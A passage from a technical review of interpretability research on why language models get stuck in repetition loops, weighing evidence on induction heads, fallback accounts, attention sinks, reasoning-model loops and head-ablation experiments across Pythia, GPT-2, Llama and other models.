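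The model's output was the same in both conditions, but its confidence differed. After natural prompts, the probability of the looping text was high from the first cycle. After prompts that contained copies, it started much lower and rose steeply. With these prompts, the entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over tokens, fell sharply after the second cycle.

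The experiment's design explains part of this difference. Greedy decoding selected the looping text after the natural prompts, so every token in it was the model's most probable choice in that context. In the other condition, the same text appears without the prompt that led to it, so the context gives no particular reason to expect it the first time. High confidence at the start of a natural loop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a different mechanism is repeating the text.

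It does bear on the fallback account, however, because a model that repeats for lack of a good prediction should be uncertain just before the loop, and these models were generally confident from the first cycle on. Mahaut and Franzon average over all the tokens in the cycle, though, which could hide brief uncertainty at the token where a cycle begins.

### What individual heads contribute

An attention head outputs a list of numbers, which researchers have to translate into a prediction before they can compare it with the loop. Mahaut and Franzon trained a translation on 10,000 separate texts to bring a head's translated output as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

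They then compared the token that would continue the cycle with the most likely token that would break it. In effect, the contrast is

contrast = P(cycle token) − P(strongest rival),

where both probabilities come from the head's translated output. If a head gives 0.20 to the cycle token and 0.05 to its rival, the contrast is 0.15. A negative contrast means that the head favours leaving the cycle. (The formula in the paper applies a softmax to the difference between the two logits. A softmax cannot be negative, so it does not match the negative values that the paper reports.)

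Two heads in Pythia-1.4B contributed strongly in both conditions, L4H4 (layer 4, head 4) and L9H9. In natural loops, their contribution rose only slightly at the first cycle, then jumped to its maximum at the second. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first few natural repetitions activate the same copying behaviour that the other prompts directly require, which is close to the weak version of the copying hypothesis.

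The delay may partly come from the cycle numbering. Cycle 0 is the bare prompt in the natural condition but already includes one copy of the repeated text in the prompted condition, so at the same cycle number the prompted context would contain one more copy. If so, the same two heads respond to the number of copies in much the same way however the loop began, which also fits the weak claim.

In natural loops, the contributions of L4H4 and L9H9 declined after the second cycle, L9H9's only slowly, while the model became more confident. In prompted loops, L4H4's contribution stayed near 0.15, but L9H9's eventually fell below zero. By this measure, the two heads alone cannot explain why the probability of repeating keeps rising.

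Two other heads behaved differently in the two conditions. L8H12 settled at about 0.15 in natural loops and was negative in prompted ones. L10H2 reached a similar level in prompted loops but never exceeded 0.05 in natural ones. Nearly all the remaining heads favoured the cycle to some degree in natural loops, while most stayed close to zero in prompted loops.

So many contributing heads look unlike a small copying circuit, and Mahaut and Franzon treat this as a sign of a separate mechanism. But these heads could still be copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* cites evidence that nearly every head copies a little, so many weak copiers might together support the natural loop. Mahaut and Franzon did not measure where their heads attend in this version, and the contrast cannot show which heads do prefix matching.

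The smallest model, Pythia-70M, complicates the case for two mechanisms. The same two heads dominated in both conditions, with a sudden increase at the second cycle. This model also looped most often after natural prompts. If natural loops were mainly a fallback without a specific circuit, we would expect to see that most clearly in the weakest model, but its natural loops resembled prompted copying more than those of any other model. The pattern in Pythia-6.9B was closer to that of the 1.4B model, though the researchers ran the 6.9B model at reduced numerical precision and treat the result with caution.

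### Heads that favour leaving the loop

In prompted loops, a few heads in Pythia-1.4B favoured a token outside the cycle, with contrasts as low as −0.18. With each cycle, more heads opposed the repetition, and they opposed it more strongly. In natural loops, no heads clearly opposed it. Mahaut and Franzon leave open what role the opposing heads play.

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described a possible parallel, copy suppression, in a head of GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. Such a head would lower the logit more as the other heads' copying grew stronger, which could explain why the opposition grows from cycle to cycle.

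Copy suppression would also be hard to distinguish from induction on an attention map. A copy suppression head attends to earlier copies of the token that the model is about to write. In a loop, these are again k−1, 2k−1 and 3k−1 positions back, where an induction head also attends. Both heads would produce the same diagonals, although the induction head would raise the token's logit and the copy suppression head would lower it.

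The opposing heads in Pythia may work differently. A head can produce a negative contrast by lowering the cycle token or by raising its rival, and the measure does not separate the two. These heads do not prevent looping, since they appear in the prompted condition, where every prompt led to a loop.

The sign of the contrast may also be misleading, because the translation learns which final predictions tend to accompany a head's output, which is not always what the head adds to the logits. For instance, a copy-suppression head is most active when the model is likely to write the token it suppresses. The translation could therefore learn to treat the head's activity as evidence for that token and give the head a positive contrast. Likewise, the widespread support for natural loops might mean that many heads carry information about the cycle without doing much to continue it.

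A head can also matter without favouring any token itself. The previous-token head in an induction circuit supplies information that the later head needs, but it need not raise the logit of the next word, so measuring only its direct contribution would miss its role in copying. Conversely, a head with a large direct contribution may be replaceable. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that when they removed individual heads, later components often changed their behaviour and made up for part of the loss, though the amount varied greatly. Removing L4H4 or L9H9 might therefore affect a loop much less, or much more, than their contrasts suggest.

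### Sampling from the two kinds of loop

Mahaut and Franzon also tested how consistently the model produced a particular text from each of the two kinds of prompt. They replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling and varied p from 0 to 1, along with the number of completed cycles in the prompt. They measured whether the output contained any repetition and how closely it matched the greedy output.

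One natural prompt was the title of a download page for a *Justice League* film. With p at 0.2, the model still repeated a title, but a different one from the title in the greedy output. At 0.6 it wrote about superhero films, and at 1 it produced a different download title without repeating it. The matching prompt with two copies gave the same loop at all three settings.

With few cycles in the prompt, nearly all outputs still contained some repetition when p was below 0.5, but the repeated text often changed. With more cycles, outputs in the prompted condition stayed close to the greedy text even at high p. Natural loops also continued to repeat but varied more in what they repeated. In their discussion, Mahaut and Franzon instead describe the prompted condition as the one where sampling changes the repeated tokens but preserves the overall pattern. This conflicts with their reported results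 for Pythia-1.4B but matches their description of Pythia-70M.

The results suggest that ordinary text before a loop continues to influence the model after several cycles. They are weaker evidence that different heads are responsible, because small differences in confidence add up over a long cycle. If every token in a 25-token cycle has a probability of 0.99, unrestricted sampling reproduces the cycle exactly about 78% of the time, compared with about 98% at 0.999. The same mechanism could therefore produce quite different amounts of variation in two cases whose confidence curves look almost identical near the top of a graph.

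### Attention to low-information tokens

The second version of *Repetitions are not all alike*, from November 2025, distinguishes prompted from natural repetition more sharply than the first and adds evidence about training and attention. It reports that prompted repetition relies on a network of heads that gradually specialize during training, while natural repetition appears early in training and has no well-defined circuit. During natural loops, attention falls disproportionately on tokens that carry little information, which Mahaut and Franzon interpret as a fallback when the model cannot retrieve relevant context.

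In the first version, L4H4 and L9H9 appeared to join natural loops after a delay, so copying might have sustained those loops. If natural loops have no defined circuit, as the new version emphasizes, the two heads may contribute only a little, alongside many other components. Both findings could hold if copying heads reinforce a loop that could persist without them, but readouts of attention and output cannot show whether it would.

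Attention to low-information tokens can also have more than one explanation. Suppose each cycle ends with a newline. At the last word before the newline, an induction head should attend to the newlines that followed earlier copies of that word, in order to copy one. Heavy attention to newlines at that step is therefore consistent with ordinary prefix matching. The head should attend elsewhere at every other step, so if newlines attract attention throughout the cycle, induction is a poor explanation.

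Transformers also give large weights to uninformative tokens in ordinary text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head. In many models, much of it goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink and which contributes little content. Heavy attention to such tokens during a loop may therefore mean that many heads contribute little, while a few others, or the MLP neurons, determine the next word.

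### Why a model stops repeating one word

Attention sinks also help explain a case in which models fail to repeat. If a user asks a model to repeat a single word many times, it may comply for a while and then switch to unrelated text. If the model were simply copying, it should instead become more certain of the word with each repetition, because each one adds another example of the word following itself.

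*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to how models recognize the first token of a text. The paper describes the process in most detail for LLaMA-2. In that model's first attention layer, heads mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it, and this makes its internal state distinctive. A few neurons in an early MLP block, which the paper calls sink neurons, respond to that state by adding very large values to it, and these values attract attention from heads in later layers.

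After a long run of one word, an attention head's output is nearly the same as it would be for a single copy. The output is a weighted average of what the head takes from the positions it attends to. If all these positions hold the same word, the average is the same as for one copy, whatever the weights. Only the text before the run makes a difference, and its share shrinks as the run grows. With equal weights, for example, ten tokens before the run account for half of the average after ten repeats but only about 1% after a thousand.

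Yona and colleagues prove that, as a word is repeated without limit, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of the word on its own. At that limit, the model would continue as if the word were the first in the text. In practice, creating a sink took about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Chen and Wang's finding that loops become steadily more secure does not conflict with this, because their curves stop at 200 copies and use longer sequences.

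Yona and colleagues also intervened on the neurons, which makes their account better supported than one based on attention maps alone. Setting the sink neurons to zero greatly reduced the unusually large values for both the true first token and the repeated ones. In a separate test, they held a sink neuron at its normal level for every later token. This restored repetition in the examples they show, but they give no overall success rate. The edited model's scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. Some words, including "dust", did not create sinks in LLaMA-2 even after many repeats, and the first layer's behaviour was specific to that model.

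This shows that a separate mechanism can end a repetition that copying would otherwise continue, at least when a single token repeats. It doesn't show that induction heads stop copying. The mechanism should have much less effect on a loop of whole sentences, because the first layer can then attend to many different tokens and should not treat the current one as the start of a text. In an example from LLaMA-1 that fits this, the model repeated "poem" many times, then switched to a passage about the United States in the 19th century. Within a few sentences, it was repeating two of them over and over.

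## What starts a loop

The first repeat in a loop is the hardest part for the copying hypothesis to explain, because an induction head has no earlier cycle to copy before the model has repeated anything.

One reply is that an induction head needs only one matching token. After a few hundred words of ordinary text, most common words have already appeared, and a model that reasons step by step may begin dozens of sentences with "Wait" or "But". Any of these words could provide that match.

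However, the same word rarely follows all of these matches. Suppose "But" has occurred six times, followed twice by "if" and once each by "the", "maybe", "that" and "we". A head that attends equally to all six matches gives "if" a third of its support and each of the other words a sixth. In an established loop, the same word follows every match, so it gets all of the head's support. A recurring "But" therefore makes copying possible before the first repeat, but the rest of the model can easily outweigh the head unless it favors no word strongly.

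### Repeating when knowledge runs out

The fallback account comes largely from *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024), which treats repetition and hallucination (inventing facts) as two things a model does when it lacks the knowledge to continue. To create that situation, the researchers wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each and prompted models to list 25 answers to each. One prompt begins a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five colours. The researchers then labelled each answer as correct, invented or repeated.

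Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more answers. Even when the prompt didn't ask for a particular number of answers, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the models grew, and invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated facts after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, and later checkpoints gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction tuning and higher sampling temperatures also generally replaced repeats with invented answers.

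Within a single list, models usually gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. The labelling partly explains this order, since an answer can't count as a repeat until the model has given it once. A repeated answer isn't necessarily a loop, because a model can list "blue" twice and then move on.

Ivgi and colleagues did not examine the models' internal components, so their results don't rule out that repetition depends on a circuit. Missing knowledge explains why the alternatives are weak, but not why an earlier answer becomes the best remaining candidate. Induction heads could cause that. In the toy copying head described earlier, a single previous occurrence raised the probability of repeating to 0.24, starting from log-odds of −4. If the alternatives were weaker and the starting log-odds were −2, the same head would raise the probability to 0.70, and the model would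 repeat itself under greedy decoding.

The fallback account also has to explain why Mahaut and Franzon found that models were highly confident from the first cycle of natural loops. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that once a model has switched to a fallback, the fallback may raise the logits of certain tokens and hide the uncertainty. That is possible, but it makes the account harder to test, because both confidence and uncertainty would then count as evidence for it.

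### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long working before they answer, which gives them many chances to get stuck in a loop. *Circular Reasoning*, from January 2026, tests them on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. (*LoopGuard* uses the same name for a different benchmark.) Three tasks are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, logical paradoxes and puzzles about who is telling the truth. The instructions require the model to show every step.

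The benchmark separates numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. These are some of the results:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
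| Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

These rates are for models that newer ones have since replaced. They also aren't fully comparable, because the researchers ran the open models at temperature 0.6 with a penalty on tokens that had already appeared, but used the default settings for Claude and other commercial models.

The numerical loops provide little evidence about how loops start, because a correct answer can look like a loop. One example problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. The benchmark counts a repeated sequence of digits as a loop once it exceeds 500 tokens, so it would count this correct answer as a loop if the model wrote each digit as one token.

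Qwen3-8B had about six times as many statement loops as its base version, which lacks the later reasoning training. Induction heads normally form early in pretraining, so both versions presumably have them. The reasoning training may have strengthened those heads, but a simpler explanation is that it taught the model to reconsider its work, which gives it more chances to return to the same point.

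### Sentences that repeat in meaning first

In statement loops, the model often repeats ideas before it repeats exact wording. To show this, *Circular Reasoning* represents each sentence by the model's average final-layer activity and groups the sentences into 200 clusters. One cluster contains both "Wait, let me think differently" and a sentence about thinking differently about the equation. In the plotted examples, the model began to cycle through the same clusters while its wording still varied.

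Strict induction copies tokens, so it can't by itself explain why a model returns to the same idea in new words. A reasoning impasse can explain this, because the model fails to find a way forward, reconsiders, and fails again for the same reason. But the sentences in a cluster also share words such as "Wait" and "differently", and averages of final-layer activity probably reflect wording as well as meaning. Induction heads could therefore already be copying fragments of earlier sentences at this stage.

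Loops seem to start developing long before the text repeats. The researchers trained a classifier to separate looping from normal activity and used it to predict statement loops under greedy decoding. Across eight models, it gave a warning before 64% to 76% of the loops, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of the outputs that did not loop, so models often show the early signs and then recover.

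### Attention to "Wait" and to recent text

*Circular Reasoning* attributes the start of statement loops to words such as "But" and "Wait", which often open a sentence at a point where the model could continue in several ways. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping outputs, these words appeared most often, and received the largest share of attention, just before repetition began.

That finding doesn't show that a recurring "Wait" gives induction heads a match, as the reply claims, because the researchers didn't test prefix matching. They measured attention to earlier copies of the same word, not to the tokens after them. The finding doesn't rule out induction either, since the variant circuit in GPT-2 includes a head that attends to the copies. Attention may also have risen simply because a word that appears more often tends to receive more attention in total.

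Once a loop is running, the models attend mostly to the first few tokens and the last 128, a pattern the paper calls "V-shaped". The paper argues that this pattern sustains the loop because the recent text consists of repeats. But the total attention to the 128-token window doesn't show which tokens within it a head attended to, so it can't establish prefix matching.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, also found unusual attention before repetition began. Correcting it reduced looping by an average of 9.8 percentage points. However, many of the loops they studied came from adversarial prompts, and they did not isolate induction heads.

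### Errors in learning

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how loops start, based on how models are trained. They compared small "student" models with the larger "teacher" model whose outputs the students were trained to imitate, a process called distillation. The test problems came from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and a response counted as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

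Under greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and the 7B version in 10%, compared with 4% for their teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning cause much of the looping. The 1.5B student also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the hardest and 13% of responses to the easiest.

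The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception. They looped more on easy problems, often because they reached the answer and then repeatedly generated text saying they would present it in plain text. Failure to solve a problem therefore can't explain every loop.

Raising the temperature removed most of the looping, but the students' responses remained much longer than the teacher's. Random choices helped them leave a loop without making them better at finding the next step.

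### How a model can learn to go back

To study such errors in isolation, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to navigate a graph. The path leads from a start node to a junction with several branches, only one of which ends at the goal. At each step in the training examples, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3.

The student easily learns to return to the start but has trouble learning which branch is right. If it can't tell the branches apart, the best it can do in training is to divide the teacher's 0.7 equally among them. With five branches, each gets 0.7/5 = 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for going back. Going back is then the student's most probable choice, even though the teacher's was the correct branch. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. Under greedy decoding, the student goes back to the start,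 returns to the junction and goes back again.

A 12-layer transformer trained on this task looped between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy runs, whereas choosing a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time. These corrected figures come from models that the researchers retrained after finding an error in how they handled padding. With shorter branches, the model learned to choose the correct branch and the loops disappeared.

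In a second version of the task, the correct behaviour was to choose among the five branches at random, return to the start after a wrong one and try again. The trained model's probabilities were close to equal, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding therefore kept picking the branch that was slightly more likely than the others, and the model visited it about 12 times per run on average. At the higher temperatures the researchers tested, the model reached the goal about 99% of the time.

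Once the training walks were changed to slightly favour unvisited branches, greedy looping stopped completely. A transformer can therefore use its record of earlier choices to avoid repeating them, if its training data favour new ones.

### Whether these errors need copying

In principle, a model can make either kind of error without copying its own output. A model given only the current node will loop if its most probable action is to go back, as in the earlier word-to-word table.

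The trained transformers can use the whole history, so copying could still have contributed, but two results from Pipis and colleagues suggest it wasn't the main cause. In the second task, the model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, which might mean it was copying its previous choice. But its second choice also stayed the same on 60% of them, even though greedy decoding had not selected it on those visits. This doesn't fully separate copying from other causes, because a branch that ranks second on one visit may have ranked first on another.

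The other result is that, in the first task, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant or drifted downward as the loop continued, depending on the version. If induction heads were driving the loop, each return should have provided another match and raised that probability. The loop persisted anyway because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, even when its lead is small.

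But these models probably do have copying circuits. The prompt lists the graph's connections as pairs of nodes, so to follow a path, the model has to find the current node in the list and write the node after it, which is what an induction head does. The experiment therefore shows that a loop can persist without copying getting stronger, but it doesn't show that a model unable to copy can loop. Also, in the training walks, one return to the start did not predict another, whereas copying does help a model predict ordinary text.

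Using a one-layer model comes closer to testing for loops without induction. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would need to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to perform induction. On the version of the graph task with shorter branches, the one-layer model looped the most, even though it should have been the weakest at induction. It returned to the start about 53 times per greedy run, compared with 10 for a two-layer model and none for the 12-layer model. However, the proof is about how the required size grows, so it doesn't strictly rule out some copying in this one-layer model, and the smaller models were also worse at the task overall.

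### Separate causes for onset and persistence

The graph experiments also show how a separate mechanism can strengthen a loop after it starts. Pipis and colleagues added endlessly looping walks to the training data of the first task, about one in a thousand. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, much like the self-reinforcement measured in language models. The original learning error still started the loop, but the added walks made the model increasingly likely to continue it.

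Induction heads could play that second role in ordinary language models, which would fit the delay of about two cycles before the shared heads in Pythia-1.4B reached their full contribution. Other components may also be involved. *LoopGuard* points out that in models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, the attention score between two positions depends on their content and the distance between them. Once the text and the model's internal activity repeat with a fixed period, every head tends to repeat its attention pattern from one cycle earlier, shifted forward by one period. This helps to stabilise a loop whatever the heads were doing when it began.

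The case that something other than induction heads starts loops is strongest for reasoning models, where learning errors and impasses explain the return to an earlier step without any copying. The case is weaker for the exact wording of the first repeat, because none of these studies measured how much induction heads contributed at the token where a natural loop began. Even a small contribution could determine whether a model that returns to an earlier idea also repeats the earlier sentence.

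An example problem from Pipis and colleagues shows how the two stages can differ. The student made a mistake, reached a contradiction and repeated the same reasoning several times. When the researchers gave the teacher the student's text up to the first contradiction, all five of its greedy continuations corrected the mistake and reached the right answer. The student eventually escaped that first loop, but later got stuck repeating a line of arithmetic. When the teacher was given the text up to that point, all five of its continuations got stuck in the same loop. This step may have been difficult for the teacher as well, but it had avoided looping when it started from the earlier text. The student's errors led to the repetitive text, which may have been enough on its own to make a stronger model loop.

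## What happens when induction heads are switched off or weakened

If induction heads cause loops, a model should loop less when researchers weaken or remove those heads. Weakening them shortened the repetition in one experiment, but removing them made the output more repetitive in another. Both results may be correct, because the experiments measured very different things. Neither experiment counted loops that arise after ordinary text.

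### Weakening the heads while a model repeats on request

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of "induction head toxicity" in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They asked five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token a set number of times, doubling the number from 2 up to 512. The models usually produced more copies than requested, and far more when the requested number was large.

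To find the heads involved, the researchers used activation patching on strings of random tokens. Each string contains a pair of tokens, A B, and ends with another A, so a model that copies will predict B. The researchers recorded every head's output on this string and then ran a version with a random token in place of B. In that second run they restored one head's recorded output at a time and measured how much of B's logit came back:

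I = (logit of B with the head restored − logit of B in the changed string) / (logit of B in the original string − logit of B in the changed string).

If these logits are 12 in the original string, 4 in the changed string and 6 with the head restored, the head's score is (6 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.25. Wang and colleagues treated the top-scoring 2% of heads as induction heads, about 20 of the 1,024 in Llama-3-8B.

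Their "toxicity ratio", τ, is the induction heads' share of the sum of all heads' absolute scores at a given step. They call a step toxic if τ is at least 0.65. As a remedy, they divide the induction heads' output at step t by log(t + c), so these heads lose influence as the generated text gets longer. They set the constant c to 2 in most tests.

Suppose that τ is 0.8 and the logarithm is 6. The induction heads' share shrinks from 0.8 to 0.8/6, or about 0.13, while the other heads keep their 0.2. The new ratio is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.2) = 0.4, well below the threshold. For any divisor d, the same calculation gives

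new τ = τ / (τ + d(1 − τ)).

This assumes that the scores shrink in proportion to the heads' output and that the change doesn't affect the other heads. With natural logarithms and c = 2, the divisor reaches 6 at about step 400.

### What the shorter outputs mean

Wang and colleagues write that the remedy gives accurate counts for requests of up to 512 repetitions. But their table shows an average of only 118.9 repetitions for a request of 512, and 186.7 with a linear version of the scaling. When they simply halved the heads' output, the repetition ran past the maximum length.

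The logarithmic scaling shortened the repetition, but it's hard to say that it fixed anything. The prompt asks for repetition, so the only error is failing to stop at the right point, and a model that stops at 119 instead of 512 has made a large error in the other direction. The scaling also weakens the heads more at every step, so whatever token would end the output will eventually outweigh them, even if they had nothing to do with the overshoot.

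The halving result is more informative. Repetition survived even though the heads that supposedly drove it lost half their output. A defender of the theory could still say that halving was too weak. Starting from a τ of 0.8, halving gives 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or about 0.67, which is just above the threshold of 0.65, and the logarithmic divisor exceeds 2 from about the sixth step onward.

Wang and colleagues did not apply the same scaling to a random 2% of heads. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the repetition ended because these heads in particular lost influence or because the whole model got worse at continuing text.

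The task also has problems. For requests for more than eight repetitions, the researchers filled in the first eight tokens of the model's answer, so the model started in the middle of a repetition and the experiment can't show how repetition starts. The repeated unit was usually a single token, which makes prefix matching hardest to distinguish from other forms of attention. The models also overshot on common tokens and often stopped early on rare ones. The basic induction rule works the same way for any token, so something else must help to determine when the repetition ends.

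The researchers also offer a proof that toxicity makes the entropy of the predictions collapse. The proof assumes that induction heads dominate the logits and push towards the existing pattern, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. The result also conflicts with long loops. Under the result, each toxic step lowers the expected entropy by at least k × τ × log V, where k is a positive constant and V is the size of the vocabulary. But entropy can't start above log V or fall below zero, so toxicity could last for at most 1/(kτ) steps. If k were 0.01 and τ were 0.65, that would be about 154 steps. The result therefore couldn't hold throughout a loop that ran to the length limit.

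The authors withdrew a later version of the paper in December 2025. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, the March 2026 survey, still presents the theory as an explanation of repetition. Even leaving the withdrawal aside, the experiment supports only the claim that strongly weakening a group of copying heads can cut short a repetition requested in the prompt.

### More repetition without the heads

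An independent researcher found the opposite effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The model's top prediction after "The capital of India is" was "home". Ablating the induction heads changed the top prediction to "India", a word already in the prompt. The researcher then tested whether ablation makes the output more repetitive in general.

Removing the top six induction heads raised the measure of local repetition by 0.3065 on average, whereas removing randomly chosen other heads lowered it by 0.0170. Restoring the original activity recovered 96.5% of the difference. The effect was largest with about four heads removed and declined as more were removed. The researcher suggests that a more heavily damaged model becomes too random to produce even local repetition. The increase was smaller in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model.

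This experiment has the random-head comparison that Wang and colleagues lacked, but the researcher counted tokens that had already appeared within a window of 20, which doesn't measure loops. In "the cat and the dog and the bird", three of the eight words are repeats, although nothing is looping. But a perfect loop of 25 different tokens would score zero, because no token repeats within any stretch of 20. The natural loops that Mahaut and Franzon collected from Pythia-1.4B averaged about 25 tokens.

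The 96.5% recovery also adds less evidence than it seems to. Ablation changed only the chosen heads, so restoring their normal activity should undo nearly all of its effect. The recovery confirms that the heads mattered to the score, which the comparison with random heads had already shown.

The result may support the fallback account, because a model that loses useful heads has weaker candidates for the next word. The overall entropy of the predictions also rose slightly after the ablation, which fits this explanation, although the researcher thought the rise was hard to reconcile with more repetition. Removing an equal number of random heads is a poor control for this explanation, because it probably does much less damage than removing induction heads.

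Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, found that ablating induction heads in GPT-2 models of several sizes eliminated serial recall, the tendency to follow a repeated token with the one that came after it earlier. So although ablation can make models in the GPT-2 family reuse more words, it can also destroy their ability to reproduce those words in order, which a long loop requires.

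### Copying that needs no matching prefix

The jump from "home" to "India" resembles what Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models and found that the models raise the logit of any token that has already appeared in the context, relevant or not. In one prompt, they put the single unrelated word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, which made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Without the added context, an unrelated token typically has a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and its appearance in the context can multiply that by 10 to 100.

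An induction head would play no role in these prompts, because they need no matching prefix before "Promotion". Entrainment also depends on meaning, since a false statement in the context raises the logit of its key word more than a true statement does.

Niu and colleagues looked for the heads that make Llama-3.1-8B susceptible to distracting context. They trained an on/off mask over the heads to widen the gap between the correct answer and the distracting word while switching off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the mask switched off 36 of the 1,024 heads. In the intact model, a distracting context raised the distracting word's average logit from 8.75 to 12.99. With the 36 heads off, it raised the logit only from 7.87 to 8.01. In one example, the context claimed that Moscow is the capital of Germany, and the question was about Nigeria. Switching off the heads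 moved "Berlin" and "Moscow" from second and fourth place among the predictions to 53rd and 68th.

Removing these heads lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 to 3 percentage points on tasks where the model has to learn from examples in the prompt, so they are unlikely to be the same heads as the main induction heads. The set also changed with the type of question, from 30 heads for questions about the languages of countries to 110 for questions about companies and their products.

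Niu and colleagues did not test loops, but entrainment could help explain the first repeat, which is hard to account for with induction. Entrainment raises a word's probability as soon as the word has appeared once. On its own, the increase is usually too small to change which word greedy decoding picks, since even a hundredfold rise from 0.001 only gives 0.1. A probability of 0.1 could still be enough if no other candidate is much more likely.

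Ordinary word prediction or induction would have to supply the word order to sustain a long loop, because entrainment favours "cat", "sat" and "on" at the same time and contains no information about which comes next. Entrainment heads could also have been among the "induction heads" that Wang and colleagues selected. The researchers' changed strings no longer contain B, so a head that favours every token in the context would recover some of B's logit and get a good score without prefix matching.

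### Removing heads after repetition has begun

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports the most direct test so far. The researchers took texts in which the model had begun to repeat itself and ablated its induction heads from the point where the repetition started. Ablating the top 3% of heads (31 in Llama-3.1-8B) sharply reduced the repetition, but ablating more brought some of it back. Ablating random heads also reduced the repetition, though by less than ablating the top 3%.

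This is the best evidence that induction heads help to sustain natural loops, since the model wrote the repetitive text itself and the experiment includes a random control. It seems to conflict with the GPT-2 result, where repetition peaked when four of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, also about 3%, were ablated. But the GPT-2 experiment began with ordinary prompts and counted reused words, so it may have detected the reuse of familiar words, while this one may have detected the loss of sequence copying.

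The reduction may partly reflect damage to the model. In a separate test, researchers gave the same Llama model ten labelled examples and asked whether a new item, such as "XHXH", followed a pattern. Removing three induction heads cut its recall on patterned letter strings by about 75%, and with more heads removed, its output was broken. Broken output may not repeat, but that wouldn't mean the model had escaped a loop in any useful sense.

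Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found a similar loss in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, with performance on abstract patterns falling by up to about 32%. In recognising repeated letters, they report that an intact model scored 67.3%, compared with 60.9% without the top 1% of induction heads and 51.3% without the top 3%, which is close to guessing. They used random heads as a control and also tested blocking the induction heads' attention to the relevant tokens instead of removing the heads. However, these models had to classify repetition, which a model can do without getting stuck in a repetition loop.

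Almost any disturbance at the right moment can prevent a loop, which is another reason to be cautious when interpreting a reduction in repetition. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some of their weights pruned, located where loops began in a set of 1,000 outputs and replaced just two tokens there. The share of outputs that degenerated fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling. Ablating a head that has no role in copying could have a similar effect if it happened to change one of those tokens. That may be why removing random heads reduced repetition in Llama.

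### Why a loop can survive ablation

A loop that continues without the induction heads is often not good evidence for another mechanism, because researchers rarely remove all of a model's copying.

Bansal and colleagues' 2023 result suggested that nearly every head copies a little. Richard Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives stronger evidence. Wang removed five induction heads from various models and measured how much of their in-context copying the models lost. The loss ranged from 3.6% to 63.7%, and was smallest in the larger GPT-2 models. He then used the models' weights to work out which heads can pass information to one another, and grouped the heads into communities. Removing the whole community that contained the five induction heads eliminated 94.7% of the copying.

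In a model where the five top heads account for 3.6% of copying, a loop that survives their removal has lost almost nothing.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed much larger numbers of heads from four current models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their prompts repeat one token several times with a different random continuation each time, and end with that token again. The researchers measured the average probability that the model gave to the earlier continuations. These are the reductions for Llama-3.1-8B:

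| Heads removed | Reduction, top induction heads | Reduction, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000094 | 0.000050 |
| 10 | 0.000134 | 0.000038 |
| 50 | 0.000181 | 0.000017 |
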